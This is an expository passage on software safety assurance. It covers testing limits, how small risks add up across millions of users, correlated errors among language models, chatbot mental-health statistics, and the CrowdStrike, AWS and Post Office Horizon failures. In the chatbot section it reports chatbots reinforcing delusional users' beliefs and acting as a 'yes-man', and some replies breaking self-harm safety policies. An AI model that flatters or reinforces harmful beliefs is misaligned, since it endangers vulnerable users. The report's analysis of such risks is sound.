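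Regulators nevertheless certify airliners, and Bloomfield and Rushby explain how that can be rational. The 50–50 rule applies when nobody knows anything else about the system, but engineers have examined its design and construction. If that work makes them 95 per cent confident that the software has no faults, then n hours without a failure make another 10n likely. Predicting a billion failure-free hours this way would still require 100 million hours of testing, so the rest of the evidence has to come from putting the system into service gradually and learning from experience. This conclusion is more optimistic than Littlewood and Strigini's, but it depends heavily on the 95 per cent figure, an expert judgement that no feasible test could confirm.

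### Different methods or more effort

Bloomfield and Rushby claim that everyday methods do not scale to critical systems, and the amount of testing required is a large part of the reason. A team that tests ten times as much can support a claim of a failure rate ten times lower. But the rates Bloomfield and Rushby associate with weak and strong assurance, one in a thousand and one in a billion, differ by a factor of a million. They argue that developers can't close that gap by trying harder or by adopting the best of ordinary practice, and that critical systems need different methods of development and justification. The methods they propose mostly concern the design of the whole system. Engineers analyse the hazards, keep the critical part small and separate, and explain why the result should be safe. Where a component is too complex to verify, they add a guard, a simpler component that checks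 its output while it runs.

The National Research Council found in 2007 that, in practice, developers of dependable systems did far more reviewing, documentation and testing than commercial developers but used the same underlying methods. The council thought this was inadequate and doubted that those methods could reliably deliver even the systems of the day. Much of its evidence came from late and expensive projects. Of 16 major FAA acquisition projects, 11 were over budget, and the total cost of the 16 had grown by more than $5.6 billion. Overruns show that the methods are an expensive way to build complex software, but they do not show that the finished systems are dangerous.

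Bloomfield and Rushby's account of aviation partly supports the council's description. They call the industry's verification methods "quite elementary". These are mostly code reviews, testing and static analysis, which examines code without running it. Mathematical proof plays little part. An avionics programmer may therefore work much as a careful commercial programmer does, but the work around the programming is different. Other engineers have traced the hazards and designed the aircraft so that no single fault should destroy it, and independent reviewers check the results. The case for different methods is stronger for this system-level work than for the coding.

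An example from computer security suggests that changing development methods can help too. Microsoft put Windows 2000 through an evaluation under the Common Criteria, an international security certification scheme. The evaluation cost many millions of dollars and continued for roughly three years after the product's release. For Windows Server 2003, Microsoft's engineers tried other measures during development, including automated code analysis and a systematic study of possible attacks. Before it was certified, that version had about half the rate of critical vulnerabilities of its certified predecessor. The comparison concerns security rather than safety, and a member of the council had taken part in the work at Microsoft, but it is a rare chance to compare the results of a demanding procedure with those of a different method.

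### What the safety records can prove

Aviation has the best-known record, with no modern accident traced to software that failed to meet its requirements. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes fit that record because the MCAS software met its requirements when it acted on a false sensor reading. The mistake was in the requirements, so more testing against them would only have confirmed that the software met them.

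DO-178C was not designed to catch such a mistake. Holloway and Graydon stress that it relies on a separate safety process to supply sound requirements and the right criticality level. Developers who follow the standard may implement bad requirements perfectly.

Flight software sometimes fails without causing an accident. In August 2005, the instruments on a Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur indicated that it was both going too fast and about to stall. An accelerometer had failed. The computer had recorded the failure, but a software flaw kept it from rechecking the device after the power was turned off and on again. When the pilot disconnected the autopilot and tried to descend, the automatic throttle made the aircraft climb 2,000 feet. The pilot landed safely back in Perth. The accident record therefore reflects pilots' skill and the design of the whole aircraft, as well as the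 quality of the code.

Even a perfect record from the example fleet of 500 aeroplanes used earlier would not show that the target had been met. The fleet flies 30 million hours in all. If a particular catastrophic failure never happened in that time, the 3/r rule would show only that its rate is below one in 10 million per hour, a limit a hundred times higher than the target. Combining different types of aircraft gives more hours, but the result is an average over different software.

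Aviation's safety record may also come partly from repairs made after certification. Aviation authorities investigate incidents and order corrections, and the FAA grounded the 737 MAX in 2019–2020. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults in service makes a fleet significantly safer over time, even if some repairs are imperfect. The National Research Council accepted that avionics software had done well, but did not see this as proof that any particular process in the standard was necessary or worth its cost. Proof would require comparable aircraft with less carefully built software, and nobody is going to fly passengers in those as an experiment.

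The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidance for Addressing Software Common Cause Failure* (2021), a draft from the US nuclear industry's trade association, cites a review by the Electric Power Research Institute of computer platforms with software built to SIL 3. The platforms had run for more than 1.6 billion hours in total, and the reviewers found no evidence of a software common-cause failure, in which several units fail together because they share one fault.

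The 1.6 billion hours would support a rate of common-cause failure below about two in a billion per hour if every hour were a separate trial. But a common-cause failure needs a trigger that reaches several units at about the same time, so a thousand units running through the same uneventful hour have not had a thousand separate chances to meet one. The figure also combines different platforms and depends on users having noticed and reported any failures. It covers only the platforms, and the institute extrapolates the result to the application software that each plant adds. The institute also had an interest in the result, since its guidance would let plants stop assuming that suitably built software could fail in this way. The review is good evidence that such failures are rare on these platforms, but without a comparison group it can't show how much of that is due to the SIL 3 methods.

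### The cost of rigour

Treating some software more strictly than other software makes sense even without proof that every objective works. The National Research Council considers it impossible to make every property of a system highly dependable at reasonable cost, even for systems of minimal complexity. Developers therefore have to decide which properties matter most and concentrate their effort there. Putting software in too high a level wastes effort that could have gone into a more dangerous function.

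Rigour also slows down changes, which can make software safer or less safe. The US Food and Drug Administration attributed 242 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998 to faulty software. In 192 of those cases, a modification to the software had introduced the defect, which is a good reason to check every modification. Yet the National Research Council notes that slow testing and certification of security patches often leaves medical devices open to attack. A rule that required level A treatment for every patch to every program would leave known vulnerabilities unpatched for longer.

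Delay can also keep useful software from people who need it. The council cited an estimate that preventable medical errors killed 98,000 patients a year in the United States, and thought software could prevent many of those deaths, for example by eliminating mistakes in copying prescriptions. If developers had to meet aviation's requirements before selling any hospital program, some of those benefits would come late or never.

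These arguments justify having a lower grade, but they do not determine which software belongs in it. Most of the cost of reviewing and testing a program does not depend on how many people use it, so the cost per user is lowest for the most widely used software. Much of that software gets only ordinary commercial checks.

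## How small risks add up across many users

Suppose a chatbot has a one-in-ten-million chance of seriously harming someone in any one conversation. The risk to each user is very small, but if people have a billion conversations with it every day, it will seriously harm about 100 people a day. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks may become intolerable in this way when everyday AI repeats them on a vast scale. Most schemes for assigning criticality levels don't account for this effect.

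The arithmetic is a single multiplication:

expected harm = number of uses × chance of harm per use

In the example, 1 billion conversations a day, each with a 1 in 10 million risk, would produce 100 cases a day, or 36,500 a year. To get down to one case a year, the developer would have to cut the risk to about 1 in 365 billion conversations. By the 3/r rule for failure-free testing, showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 1.1 trillion conversations without a case, which is all of the service's traffic for three years.

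The total risk also grows when existing users make more use of a system. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of tasks over time.

### Individual and societal risk

Someone who has one conversation a day with the imaginary chatbot runs a yearly risk of 365 in 10 million, or about 1 in 27,000. This is an individual risk, whereas societal risk concerns the harm to the population as a whole, including how many people an activity could harm at once.

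Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has published guidelines for both. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* divides risks into three regions. It normally rules out unacceptable risks whatever their benefits. People may run tolerable risks for the sake of a benefit, provided that whoever creates the risk keeps it as low as reasonably practicable. Broadly acceptable risks usually need no further action. For the risk of death, HSE suggests these boundaries:

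| Yearly risk of death to one person | Boundary |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Limit of what is tolerable for workers |
| 1 in 10,000 | Limit for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them |
| 1 in a million | Below this, broadly acceptable for anyone |

If every serious harm in the chatbot example were a death, 36,500 people would die each year, yet the individual risk of 1 in 27,000 would still be within the limit for the public. HSE accepts that an activity can pose a low average risk to each person while the total across the population is unacceptable, but it gives no figure for such a total. Its numerical limit for societal risk applies only to single events that kill many people.

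That limit comes from FN-curves, which plot the frequency (F) of events that kill N or more people against N. Imagine a chemical site where a leak kills 2 people once in 500 years, a fire kills 20 once in 2,000 years and an explosion kills 100 once in 10,000 years. Over 10,000 years, the site would average 26 accidents that kill at least one person, 6 that kill at least ten and 1 that kills at least fifty. These three numbers are points on its curve. Adding up the curve's height at every value of N gives the expected number of deaths, so two sites can have the same expected number of deaths but very differently shaped curves.

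HSE proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The imaginary site would have one such accident in 10,000 years on average, so it passes.

A system can easily meet the individual limit and still fail the societal one. Suppose ten million people use an app that tells them how much of their medicine to take, and about once in 1,000 years a faulty update gives wrong doses that kill 100 of them. Each user's yearly risk is 1 in 100 million, a hundred times lower than the level HSE calls broadly acceptable. But the faulty update happens five times as often as the societal limit allows for an event that kills at least 50 people. The app therefore fails even though it kills one person every ten years on average, while the chatbot, with 36,500 deaths a year, would meet both numerical limits because its victims die one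 at a time.

HSE derived its societal limit from the risk that the industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames posed to people living nearby. Ministers judged that risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE says the limit applies directly only to major industrial sites, so applying it to the app is just an illustration. One argument against extending the limit to widely used software is that it would penalise replacing many local services with a single one. A thousand separate sites, each exactly at the limit, would together have one such disaster every five years on average. A single service that replaced a thousand local ones would have to be a thousand times safer than all of them combined, even if it served the same number of people.

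Bloomfield and Rushby call tolerability a social and political issue that depends on who bears the risk and who benefits, so no formula can settle what the limit should be. They observe that people seem to tolerate deaths on the road more readily than deaths in aircraft or trains, and cite a judgement that death by autonomous vehicle is a hundred times less tolerable than death in an accident caused by a human driver.

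### Independent failures and shared faults

The expected total is the same whether the individual cases are independent or have a common cause, but the results can look very different. Each row below describes a system with a million users, each of whom has a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm in a year:

| How the harm arises | Most years | Bad years | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each user's risk is independent | About 100 people harmed | About 130 | 100 |
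| A shared fault has a 1 in 100 chance of occurring and harms 1 user in 100 | None | 10,000 | 100 |
| A shared fault has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring and harms everyone | None | 1 million | 100 |

Correlation measures how far one user's harm goes together with another's, with 0 meaning independence and 1 meaning that they always coincide. For N users who each have a chance p of harm, and a correlation of ρ between any two of them, the variance of the number harmed is

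Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

In the middle row, the correlation between two users, ρ, is only about 0.01. Across a million users, that raises the standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, from 10 people to about 1,000.

Hospitals can treat 100 extra patients over a year far more easily than 10,000 in a day. A shared fault may also appear without warning, because the software's record looks perfect until then, as it did for many organisations before the CrowdStrike outage of 2024. But a developer can repair a shared fault for everyone with one update, while a thousand local programs may each need a separate repair.

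Security researchers call a population of identical systems a monoculture, after a field planted with one crop that a single disease can destroy. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues applied the idea to Microsoft in *CyberInsecurity* (2003), when its software ran on most of the world's personal computers. They wanted society to depend less on one operating system, so that nobody could disrupt critical infrastructure "in a single blow" (quoted in *The Cost of Principle*, 2003).

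The article *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* reports the commentator Gartenberg's objection that any popular system attracts attackers and that monoculture isn't the cause. Geer agreed that a world running only Linux would be just as bad. But Gartenberg's objection is about how often attacks happen, while Geer's concern is how much a single attack can disable. Splitting users among four unrelated systems might not reduce the number of attacks, but each successful attack would reach fewer machines.

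Monoculture, in which many users rely on the same system, can cause harm even when the system works as intended. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own recruiter or an algorithm that ranks candidates more accurately than either recruiter. If both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking, so the firm that picks first takes the top candidate and the other gets the algorithm's second choice. The second firm's own recruiter would have ranked the candidates independently and might have chosen someone better.

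Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly mild conditions, at some level of accuracy each of two firms does better using a shared hiring algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would do better on average if they both kept their recruiters. This happens when the algorithm is only somewhat better than the recruiters; if it were nearly perfect, both firms would gain by using it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper bound on the welfare loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. It does not settle whether the same is true in other models of monoculture.

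### Whether language models make the same mistakes

Everyone who uses the same language model is exposed to the same faults. If rival models had different faults, any one fault would affect fewer people.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

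The same paper simulates 20 firms that each use a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen at random, only 0.3 per cent would have got none. Some of these rejections may be justified, because the firms all used the same job description and some applicants were presumably a poor fit for it.

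Newer models show the pattern too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. In a group of ten judges built from smaller open-weight models, the correlation was about 0.21. Dividing ten by the bracketed term in the variance formula, 1 + 9 × 0.21, gives the equivalent of only about 3.5 independent judges.

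Asking several models and taking the majority answer is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because models can make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, so the vote failed to select an available correct answer on about 14 per cent.

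Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all of them fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2 per cent of the problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 per cent. They all failed on just 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 8 per cent.

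*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) provides contrary evidence. It scored models on 62 tasks and found that one group deviated in much the same way, with a mean correlation of 0.90. But the correlation between Claude and Gemini, the two most faithful models in the comparison, was only 0.12.

A more basic objection is that even independent models will tend to fail the same questions if those questions are hard, just as two students who have never met will both tend to fail the hardest questions in an exam. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), Jo, Garg and Raghavan reanalysed data that Kim and colleagues had used and allowed for the difficulty of each question. The correlations shrank considerably, and some became slightly negative. But the statistical model had to infer difficulty from the same language models' answers, so a blind spot they all shared would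 make the affected questions look hard and hide the monoculture. Jo and colleagues conclude that the data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Hossain and colleagues partly avoided this problem by measuring difficulty with a separate group of weaker models, and the correlation between leading models hardly changed on their main dataset.

Switching to a rival model would probably not have helped a user who acted on a wrong answer, whether the models failed because of a shared flaw or because the question was hard. The cause matters more to developers, who could reduce a shared flaw by training models differently but may not be able to do the same for a question that is hard for any system.

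Shared errors cause harm only if people act on them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models on 568 questions. Part of that correlation arises because each model's error is its forecast minus the same outcome. Spiro also examined 179 questions that were open on the forecasting site Metaculus both before and after ChatGPT's launch. After accounting for forecasters moving towards the truth, the study detected no shift towards the models' predictions. The test was too weak to rule out a modest effect, and experienced forecasters are among the people least likely to copy a chatbot.

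### Chatbots and people in distress

The size of the user base has drawn the most attention in mental health. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how many users showed signs of serious trouble in a given week. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
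| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI described conversations that raise safety concerns as extremely rare. Jason Nagata, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, replied in Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* that 0.07 per cent of hundreds of millions of users can still be quite a few people. Both are accurate. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied the 0.15 per cent estimate to 900 million users and got 1.35 million people a week expressing suicidal plans or intent. This figure is higher than the earlier one only because NPR applied the same percentage to a larger user base.

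The percentages are uncertain. OpenAI warns that it has to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases, and when the rates are this low, even rare errors can inflate them substantially. A detector that wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 would produce 400,000 of the 560,000 possible cases of psychosis or mania. The categories also overlap, so adding the three rows together would count some users more than once.

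Above all, these figures count people who showed signs of distress while using ChatGPT, not people whom ChatGPT harmed. Many would have been in distress anyway, and some may have turned to the chatbot because of it. The harm caused is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the chatbot. If ChatGPT made matters worse for one in a thousand of NPR's 1.35 million people and better for two in a thousand, it would harm 1,350 people a week and help 2,700. OpenAI's percentages are compatible with these numbers and with much larger or smaller ones.

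Individual cases show how hard it is to compare outcomes with and without a chatbot. NPR reported on Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who died by suicide in February 2025. She had hidden the depth of her distress from her family and therapist but had discussed it with ChatGPT for months. A person who knew might have got her more help, but without the chatbot she might have told no one.

*Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) describes an analysis of conversations in which chatbots frequently reinforced delusional users' beliefs, including dangerous ones. Because the analysis looked only at such users, it cannot show how common the problem is. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites a *Wall Street Journal* count from October 2026 of at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting linked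 to long ChatGPT conversations the previous year. At least 13 lawsuits alleged harm from GPT-4o, a model OpenAI has since retired. Digital Trends notes that these links do not prove that the chatbot caused each incident.

According to OpenAI figures reported by Digital Trends, newer models followed the company's safety policies in roughly 99 per cent of responses during long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86 per cent for an earlier model. The failure rate therefore fell from 14 per cent to about 1 per cent. If that 1 per cent rate applied to just one reply a week for each of the 1.35 million people, there would still be about 13,500 faulty replies a week. The rate in real use may differ, and a faulty reply does not always injure anyone.

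An average can also hide the people most at risk. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that fewer than 2 per cent of teenage users talk to the chatbot for more than three hours at a stretch. If long conversations are the dangerous ones, those teenagers run a much higher risk than the average suggests. HSE assesses risks for hypothetical people, such as the person most exposed to a hazard, and recognises that a low average can conceal an unfair burden on vulnerable groups.

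Benefits add up across users, as harms do. HSE points out that electricity kills about one person in a million each year but saves many more through heating, lighting and life-support machines. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that chatbots appeal to many people because they are free, nonjudgmental and available at all hours. She thinks they can help some people who are struggling, but she also sees risks for vulnerable users. A large number of harmed users is therefore a strong reason to look for improvements, but it does not by itself show that people would be better off without the product.

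### Whether slight harms can outweigh a grave one

In the examples so far, the harm was grave but unlikely. Adding up such risks is fairly uncontroversial, because the total is a count of deaths and serious injuries. It is harder to know what to do when each person affected suffers only slight harm. Bloomfield and Rushby ask how to compare the distress that a language model might cause to a very large number of users with the risk that an AI-controlled chemical plant will cause pollution and injury. They regard this as a value judgement and leave the question open.

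One argument for adding up slight harms starts from risks people already accept. HSE lists personal convenience among the benefits for which people tolerate risk. Suppose ten million people each accept a one-in-ten-million chance of death to save a few minutes. On average, one of them will die and the rest will each save a few minutes. If taking the risk is reasonable for each of them, then many small benefits can together outweigh a death, and many small harms can presumably be worse than a death.

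Another argument compares harms in steps. Preventing a thousand cases of paralysis seems more important than preventing one death, and preventing a million people from losing a hand may seem more important still. As the steps continue to slightly milder harms and much larger numbers of people, preventing some enormous number of headaches eventually seems more important than preventing one death. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to explain which step is wrong.

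The argument against adding up small harms is that no one person suffers the total. If ten million people are briefly upset and one worker at the plant is badly burned, each of the ten million could agree that the worker has the stronger claim to protection, and upsetting another million people would not change that. On this view, the convenience example is different because each person accepts a risk for their own benefit, whereas the worker would be burned so that other people could avoid a minor upset.

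A middle position lets many smaller harms outweigh a larger one only if they are reasonably close to it in seriousness, so many cases of paralysis could outweigh a death but no number of headaches could. This fits many people's intuitions but is hard to reconcile with the argument by steps, which only compares harms that are close in seriousness.

HSE's own framework combines the two approaches. It sets a maximum risk for any individual, which benefits to others normally cannot override. Below that maximum, it mostly weighs total costs against total benefits. HSE argues that weighing totals alone would put no upper limit on the risk to one person. It also argues that relying only on individual limits can lead to disproportionate costs and to decisions based on unrealistic worst cases. HSE admits there are no generally agreed weights for comparing different kinds of harm.

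Many practical decisions about chatbots don't depend on settling the dispute. Distress is unlikely to be evenly spread, so among ten million upset users a few may be in serious danger. Slight harms can also accumulate in one person, who then suffers the total, as when someone loses a little sleep to a chatbot every night for a year.

### What incident records miss

Organisations that track harm from AI mostly count separate events. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate the severity of each entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, from negligible to catastrophic. MIT cautions that these ratings cover individual incidents, so they do not capture harms that build up across many events, such as job losses.

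The database has a similar limitation. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, notes that it had gathered more than 1,200 incidents since November 2020, but it relies on journalism and so over-represents events that attract attention. Hoffmann adds that some possible harms rarely appear as individual incidents, including the effects of overreliance on AI in education and of AI companions on human relationships.

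If a chatbot made ten million people sleep slightly worse, no single bad night would be worth reporting. To find the harm, researchers would have to compare users with similar non-users, much as epidemiologists study air pollution by comparing illness rates in cleaner and dirtier cities.

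## Large-scale harm from software treated as ordinary

Software not classed as safety-critical can do serious harm in two main ways. It can stop working when other services depend on it, or it can keep working and give wrong answers that an institution acts on. Knight wrote in 2002 that damage can come from losing a service or from corrupted information, as well as from physical effects. The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 is one of the largest examples of a lost service. Horizon, the accounting system of Britain's Post Office, produced false figures for years, and courts convicted about a thousand people in cases that relied on its data.

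### The CrowdStrike update

The Falcon sensor, the main product of the American security company CrowdStrike, monitors a computer for signs of an attack. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where it can monitor and block almost any activity. When an ordinary program fails, Windows can usually close it and keep running, but a failure in the kernel can stop the whole machine. The sensor also loads early in start-up to catch malicious software that starts before most other programs.

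CrowdStrike updates the sensor in two ways. New versions contain new code and go through long testing, including a Microsoft certification programme. Between versions, the company sends out small data files that describe newly discovered kinds of attack, and the installed sensor interprets them. This lets the company respond to an attack quickly without changing any code.

In February 2024, a new version of the sensor added a detector for attacks that misuse the channels Windows programs use to pass data to one another. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the detector's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm as long as every detection rule accepted any value in the 21st field, because the sensor then did not need to read it. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two new rules, one of which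 required a specific value in that field. The sensor had no bounds check, a routine test that an item exists before the program reads it, so it read memory past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

The file had gone through several checks, each of which had a gap in the same place:

| Check | Why it missed the fault |
|---|---|
| Building the sensor | Nothing compared the number of fields defined with the number supplied |
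| Automated tests during development | All 12 test cases accepted any value in the 21st field |
| Stress test | It used a rule that matched any value |
| Earlier releases to customers | None of their rules used the 21st field |
| Automatic validation of the new rules | The validator assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values |
| Microsoft's certification | It tested the sensor with the data files that existed at the time |

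The validator was meant to be the last safeguard, but it relied on the same mistaken definition as the rules it was checking. The two oven controllers that check each other have the same weakness, because both read the same broken sensor.

Ordinary testing could have found the fault. Even level D of DO-178C, the lowest level with any objectives, requires tests against the software's high-level requirements. If those requirements had included matching on each of the detector's 21 fields, a tester would probably have tried all of them.

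In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) uses the outage to argue that data matters as much as code but that developers validate it less often. She paraphrases the company's first explanation as saying that it had validated its code in February and had released only data the night before. CrowdStrike's later analysis still stresses, accurately, that the file was configuration data and not code, but the sensor's behaviour depended on both. The National Research Council describes a fatal case of wrong settings. A Korean Air 747 crashed in Guam in 1997, killing more than 200 people, and the council thought that a correctly configured altitude warning system would almost certainly have prevented the crash.

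### Effects and recovery

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million Windows machines had crashed. Microsoft put this at less than 1 per cent of the total, but many belonged to organisations that other people relied on. Shaw lists healthcare, banking and airlines as the worst affected, and cites an estimate of more than $5 billion in damage. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Emergency call centres in several American states had trouble taking or handling calls, and many doctors' surgeries in England lost access to appointments and patient records.

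Computers that crashed every time they started could not download the correction, and staff had to go to many of them and repair them by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) put the share of Windows sensors back online at more than 97 per cent by 24 July and about 99 per cent by 29 July. These percentages compare all the company's Windows sensors with the number online before the update, so they include machines that never crashed and make the recovery of the affected ones look faster than it was.

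The outage clearly interrupted care on a large scale, but nobody knows how many patients it injured, if any. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, who were monitoring hospital networks from outside, reported in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025 that 759 of 2,232 American hospitals showed signs of disruption that day. Of the 1,098 services they saw go down, 239 dealt directly with patient care. CrowdStrike rejected the findings, partly because the researchers had not confirmed that the affected networks ran its software. The study did not track what happened to the patients. Harm from delay is also hard to trace, since a patient who dies a month after their operation is postponed might have died anyway.

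### Whether anyone could have seen it coming

The Falcon sensor had no safety classification. CrowdStrike told customers in its standard terms that the sensor was not fault-tolerant and not intended for places where a failure could cause death or serious injury. Hospitals installed it anyway, with good reason, because criminals who break into a hospital's network can shut it down for weeks.

The ISO 26262 rule for programs that share a computer would have put the sensor in a higher class on some of those machines, because software that can halt a machine can interfere with everything else on it. But ISO 26262 is a standard for cars, and the same reasoning works in a hospital only if someone has first assigned a safety level to what the computer does. Usually no one has done this for an ordinary PC at a nurses' station.

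Even without identifying the missing 21st value, a hazard analysis could have found that one bad file might stop every protected computer at once. CrowdStrike knew that its sensor could crash a machine and that a data file could reach all its customers within minutes. The usual remedy is to release a file in stages and check for problems before each new stage, which CrowdStrike began doing after the outage. If the first stage had covered 1 per cent of the machines that crashed, and the company had stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

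When an update is staged, the machines updated last wait longer for protection against a new attack. For most attacks, a delay of an hour or two seems worth accepting to avoid a worldwide crash.

CrowdStrike was in the best position to act, since a bounds check or a staged release would have taken little effort. Customers had little control over when these data files arrived, though CrowdStrike has since given them more. Microsoft could have made it easier for security products to work outside the kernel. CrowdStrike supports that change in principle but says Windows still needs significant work before a strong security product can work without a kernel component. Hospitals and airlines could have prepared better for losing their computers, which would have reduced the harm but not prevented the crash.

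### When stopping is the hazard

Many dangerous machines can be made safe by switching them off. The Therac-20's blown fuses protected patients because a radiotherapy machine that will not start cannot burn anyone. A service that people depend on has no such safe state, because they can be harmed when it stops. Analysts who are used to machines that are safe when off may look only for harmful commands and assume that a system is safe when it does nothing.

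Anyone who asked what would happen if London's ambulance dispatch system stopped would have concluded that ambulances would arrive late, even though the system controlled no radiation beam or aircraft control surface. The National Research Council uses the system's collapse in October 1992 to show how vulnerable dispatch is to the loss of a system, even one that never sends an ambulance to the wrong address. Managers switched all of London over at once, but they could have introduced the system one area at a time. As with CrowdStrike, a gradual release would have limited the damage even if nobody had found the underlying faults first.

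The danger was harder to recognise in the pharmacy database that failed near Chicago, because the database stored records and did not control anything. A hazard analysis would still have found the danger if it had examined how people used the records, since the pharmacy relied on the database to select and distribute medicines throughout the hospital. The hospital was best placed to act, by keeping paper records or another copy that would survive a database failure.

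A hospital that stops printing its records loses the protection that paper copies gave it, and the database's supplier may never hear about the change. Shaw warns that successful products also tend to acquire new responsibilities. She argues that people should require more confidence in a product as the consequences of failure grow and as fewer humans are left to notice a problem. The National Research Council adds that automation tends to make failures rarer but more severe. A long period without failures can therefore encourage an organisation to give up the skills and paper records that would help it through the next one.

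Cloud computing makes these dependencies harder to see. On 20 October 2025, two copies of an automated program at Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing to other companies, fell out of sync and left the internet address of one of its database services blank, so software that needed the database could no longer find it. Amazon restored the address in under three hours, but other Amazon services that depended on the database took most of the day to recover. The outage disrupted many organisations and services, including banks, messaging apps and the website of Britain's tax authority.

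Neither Amazon nor its customers can do a full hazard analysis of its cloud services. Amazon does not know what each customer's software is for, and customers cannot see how Amazon's services depend on one another. A clinic that rents nothing from Amazon could still lose its booking system because the system's supplier rents from Amazon. Some financial regulators have begun to designate critical suppliers for this reason. Amazon could have prevented the program that updates network addresses from leaving one blank. Its customers could have paid for a second region or a second provider, though many would have found the cost hard to justify for a website.

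### Horizon and the missing money

The Post Office began installing Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in about September 1999. Postmasters ran most branches under contract, and the Post Office held them liable for missing money. Horizon recorded each transaction and calculated how much a branch should hold. If the branch held less, the accounts showed a shortfall, so an error in the calculation could create a shortfall when no money was missing.

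The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) has 29 entries. According to the judge's notes, five had no effect on branch accounts. Others lasted for years, including the Callendar Square bug, whose effects the judge dated from 2000 to 2010. In February 2006, a Fujitsu engineer wrote that one fault had "been around for years".

A postmaster named Latif told the court that £2,000 had vanished from the Horizon system when he moved it from one terminal to another. The Post Office, which had previously trusted him to train other postmasters, replied that this could not have happened if he had followed the correct steps. The High Court accepted his account and compared the Post Office's general refusal to consider faults in Horizon to maintaining that the earth is flat. Fujitsu's staff could also insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the postmaster knowing, which Fujitsu's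 witnesses denied until shortly before the trial.

A smaller incident shows how a false entry could lead to an accusation. In October 2012, a customer at the Lepton branch paid a phone bill of £76.09. The payment was then reversed, and the Post Office's management data recorded that the postmaster had reversed it himself. The Post Office charged him for it. He paid but, worried about his reputation, hired a forensic accountant. A Fujitsu engineer checked the original audit records and found that the postmaster had not reversed the payment. The judge observed that if the postmaster had paid and let the matter drop, the error would never have come to light.

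The audit records were much better evidence than the management data, but the Post Office often did not consult them. Fujitsu charged hundreds of pounds for each request above a yearly allowance, and some Post Office documents suggest that the price discouraged requests. The accountancy firm Ernst & Young had warned that outside developers could make uncontrolled changes to the management system and its data.

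### How the courts came to believe it

Between 2000 and 2013, the Post Office brought its own prosecutions in England and Wales, while public prosecutors handled cases in Scotland and Northern Ireland. Both used Horizon's figures to prove that money was missing, which left theft, fraud or false accounting as the explanation. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) estimates that about 1,000 people were convicted across the United Kingdom on Horizon evidence. Another 50 to 60, possibly more, were prosecuted but not convicted.

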